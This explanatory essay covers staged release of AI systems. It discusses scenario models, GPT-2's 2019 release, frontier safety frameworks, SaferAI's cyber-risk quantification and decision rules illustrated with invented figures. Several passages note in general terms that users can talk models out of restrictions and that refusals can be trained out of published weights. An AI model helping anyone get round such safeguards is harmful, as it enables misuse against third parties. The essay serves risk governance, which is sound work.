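# Governing the staged release of unprecedented AI systems with scenario models and thresholds

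## What staged release is, and why it relies on scenarios instead of forecasts

Staged release means making an artificial intelligence (AI) system available to more people, for more uses or with more functions step by step, with a decision before each step. A developer might give a new model first to a few outside researchers, then to paying customers and finally to the public. Between steps, the developer watches how people use the system, looks for signs of harm and fixes the problems it can.

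Staged release is one of several options that Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged on a scale of six levels, from systems that nobody outside the developer can use to systems whose every component anyone can download. A developer can withdraw access to a model that runs only on its own servers, but not once it has published the model's weights (the numbers that the model acquires in training and that determine its behaviour), because other people then have copies. Solaiman found no standard length for the stages, though she noted that serious research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years.

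Each step of a staged release requires some view of what the next step will bring. Developers can base that view on the record of earlier systems if the new one resembles them. When a system can do things no released system could do before, no such record exists, so developers and regulators have to work from stated assumptions about the future. The terms below describe that work, with examples about a hypothetical model that imitates voices.

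| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | A statement of what will probably happen, with a probability, all things considered | There is a 30 per cent chance that criminals will steal more than $10 million with the model in its first year. |
| Scenario | A stated set of assumptions about the future, which its authors do not claim to be likely | Banks go on accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity, and one user in 100,000 attempts fraud. |
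| Projection | What would follow, according to a model, if a given scenario held | If banks and users behave in this way, first-year losses would reach $40 million. |
| Staged release | Opening a system to more people, uses or functions step by step, with a decision before each step | The developer offers the model to twenty film studios before it offers it to the public. |
| Threshold | A level, fixed beforehand, of capability, risk, safeguard strength or observed harm that decides whether a stage may begin or continue | The public stage may begin only if the model refuses at least 99 of 100 test requests to imitate a stranger. |
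| Time limit | The shortest or longest period a stage, permission or restriction may last before a new decision | The studios' access ends after six months unless the developer renews it. |
| Review trigger | An event or measurement that forces a new decision before the planned date | One confirmed fraud with an imitated voice brings the review forward. |

A scenario model turns scenarios into projections of harm or benefit, so that a developer or regulator can compare release rules.

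### Forecasts, projections and the missing past cases

Forecasters normally estimate an event's probability by starting from a class of comparable cases. An insurer can estimate how many of its drivers will crash next year because it has records of many drivers over many years. The economist Frank Knight based his distinction between risk and uncertainty on this point in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). Under risk, people know the distribution of outcomes in a group of cases, either by calculation or from past statistics. Under uncertainty, they generally cannot form such a group because the situation is nearly unique.

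The harms that depend on an AI system's new ability fall under uncertainty. Nobody has data on how many people with access would try to misuse the ability, how many attempts would succeed, how quickly the targets would adapt or how much damage a success would do. A forecaster can still estimate a probability, and an informed guess may be better than none. But two forecasters who use different comparisons, such as earlier chatbots and earlier hacking tools, can reach very different numbers, and no record shows which is closer. The novelty is also a matter of degree. For example, a modeller can use the long history of bank fraud to estimate the size of a typical theft, even if the means are new.

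Forecasting is difficult even before a system is released. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2023), said in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* that the general improvement of AI systems is predictable, but that it is very hard to predict when they will acquire specific skills, including dangerous ones. He compared this to a car industry in which any new model might spontaneously gain the ability to reach supersonic speed.

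Other fields that have to plan under such conditions separate forecasts from projections. For epidemics, Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario Design for Infectious Disease Projections*, define a forecast as an unconditional prediction and a scenario projection as a conditional one. A projection can include probabilities, but these are usually the probabilities of outcomes once certain conditions hold, and the modellers do not usually say how probable the conditions are. Climate scientists use a similar vocabulary. According to the IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a glossary from the United Nations' climate panel, a projection becomes a forecast when somebody labels it "most likely". (The panel also requires a scenario to be plausible and internally consistent, which is a sensible demand to make of AI scenarios too.)

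A projection can estimate the harm from a release if its assumptions hold, and show which release rule does better under them. For example, a modeller can project the losses if the developer opens the voice model to everyone at once, and the losses if the developer first gives banks six months' warning. If the warning leads to a better result in every scenario considered, even after counting the benefits that the delay postpones, the developer has a reason to give it without knowing which scenario will come about. The comparison can also hold despite errors that would make a forecast badly wrong. If there are twice as many fraudsters as assumed, both projections of losses are too low, but losses may well still be smaller with the warning. If the better option differs between scenarios, the developer cannot choose from the projections alone.

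A projection made this way can be correct and still useless. If banks stop accepting voices as proof of identity a week before the release, the $40 million figure may still correctly describe what would have happened otherwise, but it doesn't help the developer decide what to do now. *Projection scenarios of body mass index (2013–2030) for Public Health Planning*, a study of obesity in Quebec, acknowledges this problem. It describes its projections as mathematically rigorous, but accepts that the validity of the results depends on a largely qualitative choice of scenario, and that nobody can quantify how accurate that choice is. Researchers who compared projections of pandemic reopenings with the outcomes found that this dependence also makes models hard to check afterwards.

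Staged release partly makes up for the lack of past cases. Each stage produces real cases of a kind that did not exist before, and a time limit or review trigger requires the developer to examine them before going further. However, these cases come only from users the developer chose to admit, and a group of twenty film studios, for example, is unlikely to behave like the general public.

### The release of GPT-2 in 2019

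Discussions of staged release often cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. OpenAI's announcement of 14 February 2019, *Better language models and their implications*, presented samples that stayed coherent for a page or more. It also warned that people could use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, fake social media posts, and produce spam and phishing messages. OpenAI therefore held back the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, whose count is a rough measure of its size), and published a version with 124 million. It released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November.

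OpenAI described its decision as an experiment. In May it explained that the intervals between releases were meant to give people time to study the models, discuss the consequences and evaluate the effects of each step. In deciding to release the 355-million-parameter version, it considered, among other factors, how easily different users could get coherent text from each model size, how soon others might replicate the work, evidence of actual use, and demand for beneficial uses. OpenAI did not set a level for any of these factors, so they were not thresholds in the sense given above.

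In the meantime, OpenAI shared the larger versions with selected partners. By August, four research organizations were studying them: Cornell University on whether readers believe synthetic text, a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute on extremist uses, the University of Oregon on bias, and the University of Texas at Austin on detection. OpenAI warned in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million version, could change the plan for the last step. This was close to a review trigger, but OpenAI did not specify how much misuse would change the plan.

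Among the measurements taken between stages, the Cornell results most visibly affected OpenAI's decision about the next step. In one group of readers, 72 per cent found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. This result made OpenAI more cautious. Later the researchers asked people to rate the credibility of output from three model sizes out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version received 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, the small final increase made the company more inclined to release the full model.

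Other findings were less reassuring. The Middlebury researchers showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that recognized about 95 per cent of the full model's output, but it had estimated in August that a usable system would need to recognize at least 99.9 per cent. In November it reported no strong evidence of misuse but conceded that it could not be aware of all threats, since people who had downloaded the weights could run them without OpenAI's knowledge. The absence of known misuse also doesn't establish that the delay worked, because there may have been little misuse to prevent.

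Events outside the company also weakened its control. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip maker NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the independent researcher Connor Leahy announced that he had replicated the model and intended to publish it. Other developers had already published larger models by the time OpenAI released the full GPT-2, and the company said it kept to its plan because it wanted to provide a complete test case. Staged releases can also fail because of leaks. Stability AI began releasing its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages in 2022, and Solaiman records that the weights leaked 12 days after the first stage opened.

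When OpenAI delayed GPT-2's release, some researchers considered the delay a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). A later survey, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), treats the delay as an attempt to buy time. To improve on this approach, it proposes that a neutral third party decide who receives early access, because testers who depend on the developer for access may hesitate to report unflattering results.

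### If-then commitments and frontier safety frameworks

OpenAI decided how to release GPT-2 as it went along. In 2023 developers began to write down beforehand which abilities would require which protections. METR, then called ARC Evals, is a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities. Its policy director, Painter, recalled in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025) that METR formulated the idea early in 2023 with advice from the researcher Paul Christiano. That September, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) listed the components as limits on capability, protections, tests, a planned response and accountability. Anthropic published the first policy from a major developer on 19 September. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* emphasizes the commitment to pause whenever the company's models exceeded what its safety procedures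 could handle. Semafor reported in February 2026, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic had dropped this pledge. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) stated the general rule: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or development until they are. Sixteen companies promised such policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and twelve companies had published one by the end of 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). These policies, which tie capability levels of a developer's strongest models to required safeguards, are now generally called frontier safety frameworks.

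An if-then commitment doesn't require a forecast of when a dangerous ability will arrive. People who expect it next year and people who think it will never arrive can agree on the same rule, because the rule imposes little burden if the ability does not appear. But the commitment depends on tests that detect the ability in time, and METR acknowledged in 2023 that nobody could be sure of building tests that detect early warning signs without constant false alarms.

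### The objection that staging is superfluous

Customers can use many leading models only through the developer's servers. For these models, "staged release" has no precise meaning, but it usually implies starting with fewer users or fewer functions. Sceptics doubt that this adds much. They argue that a new model rarely goes far beyond the previous one, so experience with the earlier model can make up for the lack of past cases. They add that a competent developer should have other protections: tests that reveal dangerous abilities before release, a safety margin in case the tests miss something, refusals that withstand trickery, and monitoring of user requests. If all of these work, they argue, a limited first stage would catch no further problems.

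The argument is persuasive for routine updates but weaker for published weights, where a mistake is permanent. It also leaves out what a developer can learn by withholding functions. A model often becomes more capable inside scaffolding, software that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. A developer can hold back its best scaffolding for a few weeks while watching for problems. Users can build their own, which limits the benefit, but rate limits and monitoring make some forms of scaffolding harder to use.

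In cybersecurity, the assumption that AI models advance in small steps held up poorly in 2026. OpenAI's framework, which METR quotes, defines the Critical level as a meaningful risk of a new kind of severe threat "with no ready precedent". OpenAI first treated a model as High, the level below, in February 2026, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. It rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra* that September. Both ratings are the company's own, and the High rating was precautionary, so they are a poor measure of how much the two models differ in ability. But if the Critical rating is right, the record of earlier models cannot show what would happen if the public had access to this ability.

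The assumption that other protections work is harder to test from outside. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment described reliable refusal as an open problem, since users could talk models out of their restrictions on nearly any task. Painter noted in 2025 that on METR research tasks designed to take experts eight hours, models already performed about as well as the experts did in their first two. As models improve, testers find it harder to devise tasks that a model fails, which makes it harder to show that a dangerous ability is absent. The developer must then rely on refusals and monitoring, and a first stage with few users is a comparatively easy way to find out whether these work. The objection therefore supports exempting routine updates, provided the developer has evidence that they are routine.

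## Building a scenario model of the harm a release could do

When a release is not routine, the developer needs to estimate the harm it could do, and a test score alone is not enough. In December 2025 the nonprofit SaferAI published *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), which describes how to turn test scores into expected losses. Murray and colleagues object that frontier safety frameworks set thresholds only for capabilities, which are the source of a risk and not the risk itself. They would like a developer to be able to state, with 90 per cent confidence, that a model with a given score will cause expected damage of more than $1 billion a year.

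The method has six steps. The modeller chooses which attacks to model, breaks each one into factors, estimates what those factors would be without AI, selects test scores that might show how AI changes them, asks experts to estimate the changes, and combines their estimates. SaferAI intends the method for several kinds of AI risk but has tried it in depth only on cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses it to model nine types of attack.

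### Breaking an attack into factors

To choose which attacks to model, the modeller combines lists of possible attackers, targets and methods. Attackers range from hobbyists to the most capable states. Murray and colleagues count 560 combinations in their lists, far too many to model. They drop the implausible ones (hobbyists rarely attack well-guarded defence targets), favour attacks that have been common in the past, and keep those in which AI could make attackers more skilled or let them do more. They call each remaining combination a "risk scenario". "Attack type" is a clearer name, because "scenario" can also mean a possible future, and one future can include several types of attack in the same year, whose harms add up.

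The modeller then calculates the expected harm per year from each attack type by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt.

In an invented example, a developer has trained a model that finds software flaws much better than any released system, and is considering releasing it. Its modellers assume that without the new model, 50 criminal groups would each try to break into companies 4 times a year, 5 per cent of the attempts would succeed, and each success would cost the victim $20 million. That gives 200 attempts and 10 successes a year, for an expected annual harm of $200 million.

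Keeping the factors separate is useful because AI can affect each one differently. It might let existing groups attack more often without making any single attack more likely to succeed, or it might attract people who previously lacked the skill.

The chance of success usually has to be broken down further, because an attack consists of several steps. The cyber study takes its steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 kinds of goal, such as gaining access or stealing data. Murray and colleagues assume that every step they include must succeed, so they multiply the chances, and small improvements at each step compound. If an attack has three steps and each succeeds half the time, the whole attack succeeds 12.5 per cent of the time. If AI raises the chance at each step to 60 per cent, the whole attack succeeds 21.6 per cent of the time, an increase of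 nearly three quarters. Where attackers can try several routes to the same goal, the modeller works out the chance that at least one succeeds, which is 44 per cent for two independent routes with chances of 30 and 20 per cent.

Adding steps can make a model better or worse. A narrow step is easier to match with a test, and it can show where a defence would help most. But experts who estimate narrow steps may each picture a different attack, so the combined figure may not match any attack that could happen. An expert who judges the attack as a whole can also allow for routes that the modeller forgot to list.

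### Estimating the baseline

SaferAI's baseline is the harm attackers would do with little or no help from AI. The modellers take figures from police, government agencies, security companies and case studies, and an expert reviews each attack type. The data is poor. Attackers don't publish their failures, victims often hide attacks to protect their reputations, and sources can give widely different values for the same statistic. Ransom payments also change a lot from year to year, so even an accurate figure can soon be out of date.

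Criminals can already use other AI models, so some of the increase over this baseline, a world without AI, will occur whatever the developer does. To estimate the effect of a release, the developer should compare a year with the release to a year in which it withholds the new model but older ones remain available. The $200 million in the invented example is a baseline of this second kind.

### Linking test scores to harm

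To estimate how a new model would change each factor, the modeller needs key risk indicators, which are measurable proxies, such as test scores, for risks that cannot be measured directly. The modeller could also use incident reports, or experiments that measure uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the AI system than without it. Murray and colleagues chose benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) because they are cheap and allow comparisons between models. They looked for benchmarks that current models had not mastered, that researchers trusted, and whose tasks resembled steps of a real attack.

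Most of the cybersecurity benchmarks they examined failed these criteria, often because the questions were multiple-choice. The cyber study uses two benchmarks. Cybench contains 40 puzzles from hacking competitions and lists how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench contains real software flaws from programmes in which companies pay outsiders to report them. Murray and colleagues use Cybench mainly for factors involving cryptography or creative use of tools, and BountyBench for factors involving the exploitation of flaws.

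The link from a score to a factor comes from expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting judgements when data is missing. The experts see a benchmark task and estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to a model would be to complete a given step of the attack if that task were the hardest the model could solve. Solving a task means succeeding more than nine times out of ten. The experts do this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, each time giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies within that range. They work alone, discuss their answers, and then revise them alone. A developer can then test a new model and look up the corresponding estimates without asking the experts again.

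The process takes a lot of work. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They covered only one attack type, in which a criminal group breaks into a small or medium-sized company, steals its data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom. This attack type had ten factors with five tasks each, so an expert would have made 50 estimates per round if SaferAI had not skipped steps that already succeeded at least 85 per cent of the time. For the other eight attack types, SaferAI had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produce estimates in the roles of five different security experts. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

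The discussion among the human experts shows why AI's skill at finding flaws need not lead to a matching increase in crime. Some argued that AI would bring few new groups into ransomware, because newcomers mainly lack the trust of established gangs, one of which demanded a deposit from its partners. Others thought new groups could manage without partnering with them. The experts agreed that AI could speed up the slow technical work but were unsure whether groups would use the time saved to attack more often, since more attacks would attract attention.

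### Combining the estimates

Each factor is now a range instead of a single number. Monte Carlo simulation combines the ranges by repeatedly drawing a random value from each, with values near the best guess more likely, and multiplying them. Multiplying only the best guesses would hide the uncertainty, and multiplying only the highest values would describe a year in which everything goes wrong at once. Suppose that experts expect each of the 50 groups in the invented example to make between 3 and 12 attempts with the new model and to succeed between 4 and 16 per cent of the time, while each success still does $20 million of damage. A draw of 5 attempts and 10 per cent gives $500 million. A draw of 9 attempts and 12 per cent gives $1,080 million. After thousands of draws, the modeller can report the share that exceed $1 billion as a probability. This probability holds only under the model's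 assumptions.

SaferAI runs the simulation on a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked quantities in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that the first affects the probabilities of the second. In the cyber study, arrows run from the benchmark scores to the numbers of attackers and attempts, the damage and the chance of completing each step. That chance also depends on success at the previous step. When the modeller enters an AI model's scores, the estimates for all the linked factors change.

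Each draw takes all its values from one expert. Someone who is pessimistic about one factor may be pessimistic about the others, and mixing answers from different experts would lose this pattern. However, the network has no link between the chance of success and the number of attackers. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that one would expect more people to try an attack as it becomes more likely to work. Leaving out this link probably makes very bad years look rarer than they would be.

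### The results for cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues compared the baseline with two levels of AI. The lower level represents the best models of October 2025, and the higher level represents a model that reliably solves the tasks in both benchmarks. At the lower level, expected losses were above the baseline for seven of the nine attack types, with the biggest increase in phishing by amateurs. At the higher level, expected losses were significantly larger still. No single factor accounted for the increases across all types, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, or the reverse.

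The range of the estimates also grew with the level of AI for almost every attack type. In the human estimates for ransomware, the average loss was higher than three quarters of the simulated results because a minority of very large losses raised it. A developer that published only the average would give readers a poor idea of both the typical loss and the worst ones.

SaferAI compared the nine experts' estimates with the language model's for ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. On probabilities, the language model stayed within 6 per cent of the human estimates on average and never differed by more than 15 per cent. They may have agreed partly because a probability cannot exceed 100 per cent and both groups started from the same baseline. On quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, the language model's estimates were up to 70 per cent lower. Such gaps grow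 when the factors are multiplied. If all three quantities were 70 per cent lower, the projected harm would be about 37 times smaller. In some cases, the human experts projected an increase in harm more than ten times as large as the language model did.

The language model also produced some odd results. It sometimes estimated that an AI would help attackers less if it could solve a harder task, even though such an AI was assumed to solve the easier ones too. And for two attack types, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, expected losses fell below the baseline at the 2025 level. The language model's explanation was that unreliable AI tools could mislead attackers, which is possible. But Murray and colleagues identify a second cause. The baseline ranges included a small chance of very high values, which raised the average. The language model often gave narrower ranges, so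 the average fell even where the best guess had hardly changed. At least part of the apparent drop in losses therefore comes from the narrower ranges, not from any effect of AI on attackers.

SaferAI advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers and considers them more suitable for comparisons, such as deciding which defences to improve first. This is sensible because the numbers for eight of the nine attack types rely on a language model whose estimates differed greatly from human ones in the only direct comparison. The numbers are also a year old, so the study's "state of the art" models are no longer the best available.

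### Estimating what safeguards prevent

The cyber estimates assume that attackers can use all of the AI's abilities. This assumption fits a model with public weights. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests, monitor users and close accounts, and its projections should reflect how well these measures work. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the harm by the probability that attackers obtain unrestricted access, but they left this factor out because determined attackers could get past the safeguards of most models at the time.

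Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, start instead from how much effort people need to defeat the safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes safety cases based on a model's lack of a dangerous ability from those based on safeguards that contain it. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' invented example can only argue from safeguards, since its model clearly has the ability.

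The developer first has experts write a set of harmful requests that represent what an attacker would need. It then pays testers to get the protected model to fulfil them, and records how many requests each tester succeeds with and how long they take. The testers should be at least as skilled and well equipped as the attackers the developer is worried about, and they should earn more when they succeed. From these records, the developer draws a curve showing how much time the safeguards would make an attacker spend.

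That curve feeds into a model of how attackers behave. For each case, the expected harm per year is

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a success, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for somebody who invests time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how much time different attackers are willing to invest. The integral is the average chance of success across patient and impatient attackers. The developer calculates *R* for a world without the model and for a world with the protected model, and the difference is the harm that the release adds.

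In this scenario model, safeguards work by making success take longer. Suppose somebody using an AI system without safeguards needs eight weeks to reach a 10 per cent chance of success, and the safeguards add four weeks. The same chance now takes twelve weeks, and anyone who would have given up after ten weeks never reaches it. But if nearly everyone is willing to keep trying for a year, the same safeguards prevent very little. Testers can measure the delay, but the developer still has to rely on experts to estimate the attackers' patience.

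The model can also show how fast a developer would have to react if the safeguards suddenly stopped working. In an illustrative simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk took three months to cross the acceptable level because attacks in progress needed time to finish. A developer that could fix the problem or restrict access within one month would therefore act in time. Both periods depend on assumptions chosen for the illustration. The argument fails if an attacker can do great harm within days, which Clymer and colleagues leave as an open question.

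A full safety case has to support several other claims, for instance that the test requests represent real misuse, that the model behaves in the tests as it does with customers, and that the safeguards stay in place. In the published example, much of the evidence for these claims is again expert assessment. The paper describes its calculation as a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters, but considers it generally more useful than having no model. It acknowledges that some of the model's assumptions are false, though a developer can choose cautious values. If the values are too cautious, repeated false alarms will burden the developer with unnecessary restrictions.

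Two of the assumptions fit the invented example badly. Clymer and colleagues consider novices with less than $30,000, while the example concerns organized criminal groups, which may have more skill and patience. They also assume that the number of attempts per year stays fixed when the safeguards fail, but groups that discover an easy way to use a powerful model may well attack more often. The developer could still use the tests to judge how well its safeguards work, but it would need different estimates of who attacks and how often.

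### Three scenarios for the invented model

The developer's modellers do not know how well the safeguards will hold once thousands of people use the model, so they write three scenarios. In Scenario A, the safeguards hold, and criminal groups get only a little help, from requests that look harmless. In Scenario B, the safeguards partly fail, and these groups sometimes get the help they want. In Scenario C, the safeguards fail widely, and most of the groups can use the model's full skill. The example and the figures below are invented.

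| | Groups | Attempts per group per year | Chance of success | Successful attacks per year | Harm per year | Increase over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: no release | 50 | 4 | 5% | 10 | $200 million | – |
| Scenario A: safeguards hold | 50 | 4 | 6% | 12 | $240 million | $40 million |
| Scenario B: safeguards partly fail | 50 | 6 | 8% | 24 | $480 million | $280 million |
| Scenario C: safeguards widely fail | 50 | 10 | 15% | 75 | $1,500 million | $1,300 million |

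The release adds more than 30 times as much harm in Scenario C as in Scenario A, although the AI model is the same. The developer would therefore learn more from better evidence about the safeguards than from a more exact measurement of the model's skill. The scenarios have no probabilities, so the table does not give an overall expected harm.

An error in the damage per attack changes every row by the same proportion, but an error in the chance of success under Scenario C changes only that row and can change which release rule looks best. The table also assumes 50 groups in every scenario. If easy access attracted another 50 groups in Scenario C, the harm would rise to $3 billion. But companies could use the same model to find and repair their own flaws, which would reduce the chance of success in every scenario.

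### Missing attacks, shared errors and test scores

A scenario model can project harm only from the attacks its builders include. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, report that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature and that most organizations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. One of them also worked on both SaferAI studies, so they are not entirely independent of SaferAI. SaferAI does make such a list, but its selection favours attacks that have been common before. Murray and colleagues reply that new kinds of attack probably make up a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months. This is a reasonable defence for a model slightly better than its predecessors, but a weak one for a model with an unprecedented skill, because an important part of what its developer needs to know is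 which attacks the skill makes possible for the first time.

Multiplying a baseline also does not work for a kind of attack that nobody currently attempts, because zero multiplied by any increase is still zero. The modeller has to make up the number of attackers and attempts instead. Murray and colleagues accept this, and they say that entirely unforeseen attacks would require a different approach. They also accept that their nine attack types do not add up to the total risk from AI-assisted cybercrime. For the invented developer, the $1,500 million in Scenario C is the harm from one kind of attack, and is neither a worst case nor an upper limit on the harm from the release.

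The cyber study also leaves out new measures by defenders, which could make its projections too high. Murray and colleagues justify this by arguing that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders, and say a later version could include defences. A developer could test how much this assumption matters by adding a scenario in which companies receive the model first.

Shared errors among experts are harder to detect. If all nine experts set three of the factors at half their true values, the projected harm will be one eighth of the true figure, and the simulation cannot reveal the mistake because it draws only from the experts' own ranges. A narrow spread may mean only that the experts read the same reports. Discussion between the rounds can spread a misunderstanding as well as correct one. The experts who reviewed the baselines saw finished figures, which may have anchored their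 judgements. The five simulated security experts were a single language model given five descriptions, so they very likely shared its errors. Their answers did vary less than those of the human experts.

SaferAI replies that it has no better source than expert judgement. No data links benchmark scores to criminal success, and the nuclear industry also relies on expert judgement where events are rare. Having several people make estimates separately before they talk reduces individual bias. In a small check, SaferAI replaced three of the twelve probabilities in a baseline with false ones, added false explanations, and sent them to a reviewer, who objected to all three. This shows that he read the figures critically, but one reviewer is very little evidence, and the check could not expose an error that he shared with the modellers. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that two methods can agree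 and both be wrong. They hope to publish predictions before experiments on uplift and compare them with the results.

Publishing the numbers has an advantage over publishing a verdict such as "moderate risk", because a critic can replace a factor that seems wrong and see whether the conclusion changes.

A good benchmark score may also not carry over to real attacks, because a puzzle from a hacking competition has a known solution and no defender watching for intruders. The method for converting scores to a single scale is rather rough too. An OpenAI system, the strongest on BountyBench for which SaferAI had results, had solved 5 of the 47 tasks, which SaferAI ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in order of difficulty. Murray and colleagues placed the system on the scale using a procedure they call imperfect. They added the positions, which gives 113, and found the longest run of tasks, starting from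 the easiest, whose positions add up to no more than that. That run contains 14 tasks, so the study treats the system as able to solve the 14 easiest, though it had solved only two of them.

For some factors, the benchmarks measure the wrong skill. Neither tests the ability to deceive people, yet the largest projected increase at the 2025 level was in phishing. That estimate may well be right, since writing convincing messages is an obvious use of a language model, but it must come mostly from the estimator's general knowledge of AI rather than from the scores. The human experts had the same difficulty with ransom negotiations. Many felt unable to infer from programming tasks whether a model would be good at persuading a company to pay.

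SaferAI replies that it asks experts to consider what else a model could probably do if it solved a given task, and that direct experiments have limits too. They are expensive, nobody can recruit a state's best hackers for one, and they can measure only systems that already exist. The last limit doesn't affect a developer deciding on a release, since it already has the model. The hypothetical developer could give volunteers some test software and measure how many more flaws they find with the model than without it. This would replace one of the experts' guesses with a measurement, though it would not show how many criminals will attack.

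## Choosing a release rule when the scenarios disagree

The decision to release the invented model depends on its benefits as well as its harms, because holding it back would deny companies its help in repairing their own software. Suppose a full release would bring benefits of $600 million a year in every scenario. Subtracting the added harm leaves a net benefit of $560 million in Scenario A and $320 million in Scenario B, but a net loss of $700 million in Scenario C.

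The developer could also hold the model back, which would bring no benefit and no added harm, or it could stage the release. Staging delays some of the benefits, but it lets the developer repair weak safeguards before most people have access and, in Scenario C, withdraw access from everyone except a few trusted users. The table gives the net benefit of each option in millions of dollars, again with invented figures.

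| | Scenario A: safeguards hold | Scenario B: safeguards partly fail | Scenario C: safeguards widely fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 560 | 320 | −700 |
| Staged release | 430 | 350 | 200 |
| Holding back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Staging beats holding back in every scenario, so the developer can reject holding back without knowing any probabilities. The choice between full and staged release is harder because full release is better in Scenario A but much worse in Scenario C.

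The table adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. The benefits go largely to the developer's customers, while the victims of an attack may never have used the model. A developer that counted only its own revenue would get different figures and perhaps a different answer.

### Expected value, worst case and regret

To find an option's expected value, the developer multiplies its result in each scenario by the probability of that scenario and adds up the products. If nobody can defend one set of probabilities, the developer can try many. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the probabilities of the three scenarios. Full release has a higher expected value than staging only if

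130*a* > 30*b* + 900*c*

This is impossible if *c* is more than about 13 per cent, however the remaining probability is split between A and B. Two colleagues who put the chance of Scenario C at 20 and 60 per cent respectively can therefore both choose staging without settling their disagreement. Someone who is almost certain that the safeguards will hold would still choose full release.

A more cautious rule is to compare each option's worst outcome and choose the least bad. These are −700 for full release, 200 for staging and 0 for holding back, so staging wins again. The rule needs no probabilities, but it can reject a large gain to avoid a much smaller loss. If staging lost $50 million in Scenario C, the developer would have to hold the model back and give up $430 million in Scenario A.

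Minimax regret, a rule associated with the statistician Leonard Savage, avoids this problem. An option's regret in a scenario is how much worse it does than the best option for that scenario. In Scenario A, for example, full release is best and staging brings $130 million less, so staging has a regret of $130 million. The developer finds each option's largest regret across the scenarios and chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

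| Regret ($ million) | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 0 | 30 | 900 | 900 |
| Staged release | 130 | 0 | 0 | 130 |
| Holding back | 560 | 350 | 200 | 560 |

Staging is clearly the better choice under minimax regret, and it would still be if it lost $50 million in Scenario C. However, this rule gives an unlikely scenario as much influence as a likely one.

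### When access cannot be withdrawn

Staging does well in Scenario C only because the developer can take access away. If it can't, the harm reaches the full $1,300 million and the delay still reduces the benefits by $150 million, so staging produces a net loss of $850 million. Holding back then becomes the best option in that scenario, and the regrets change.

| Regret ($ million) | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C | Largest |
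|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 0 | 30 | 700 | 700 |
| Staged release | 130 | 0 | 850 | 850 |
| Holding back | 560 | 350 | 0 | 560 |

Holding the system back ranks first, and staged release ranks last because it delays the benefits without preventing the harm. A first stage is useful only if the developer can still act on what they learn from it.

The three rules no longer agree. Minimax regret and comparing worst outcomes both favour holding back, but expected value does so only if Scenario C is quite likely. Full release has a positive expected value if the probability of Scenario C is below about 31 per cent and a negative one if it is above about 44 per cent. Between those figures, the result depends on the chances of A and B. A developer that thinks Scenario C has a 10 per cent chance could reasonably object that minimax regret is too cautious.

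This objection is weaker for published weights, because people who run their own copies can often remove the model's refusals with further training. Scenario C is then more realistic than Scenario A, at least for a model that already has the dangerous skill. The benefits may also be larger than in the table, since anyone can study or adapt the model.

Staging can still help with published weights if the developer releases weaker versions first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. If the developer then finds evidence of misuse, it can withhold the next version, although it cannot recall those already released. But if only the strongest version has the unprecedented skill, experience with weaker versions will reveal little about how people would misuse that skill.

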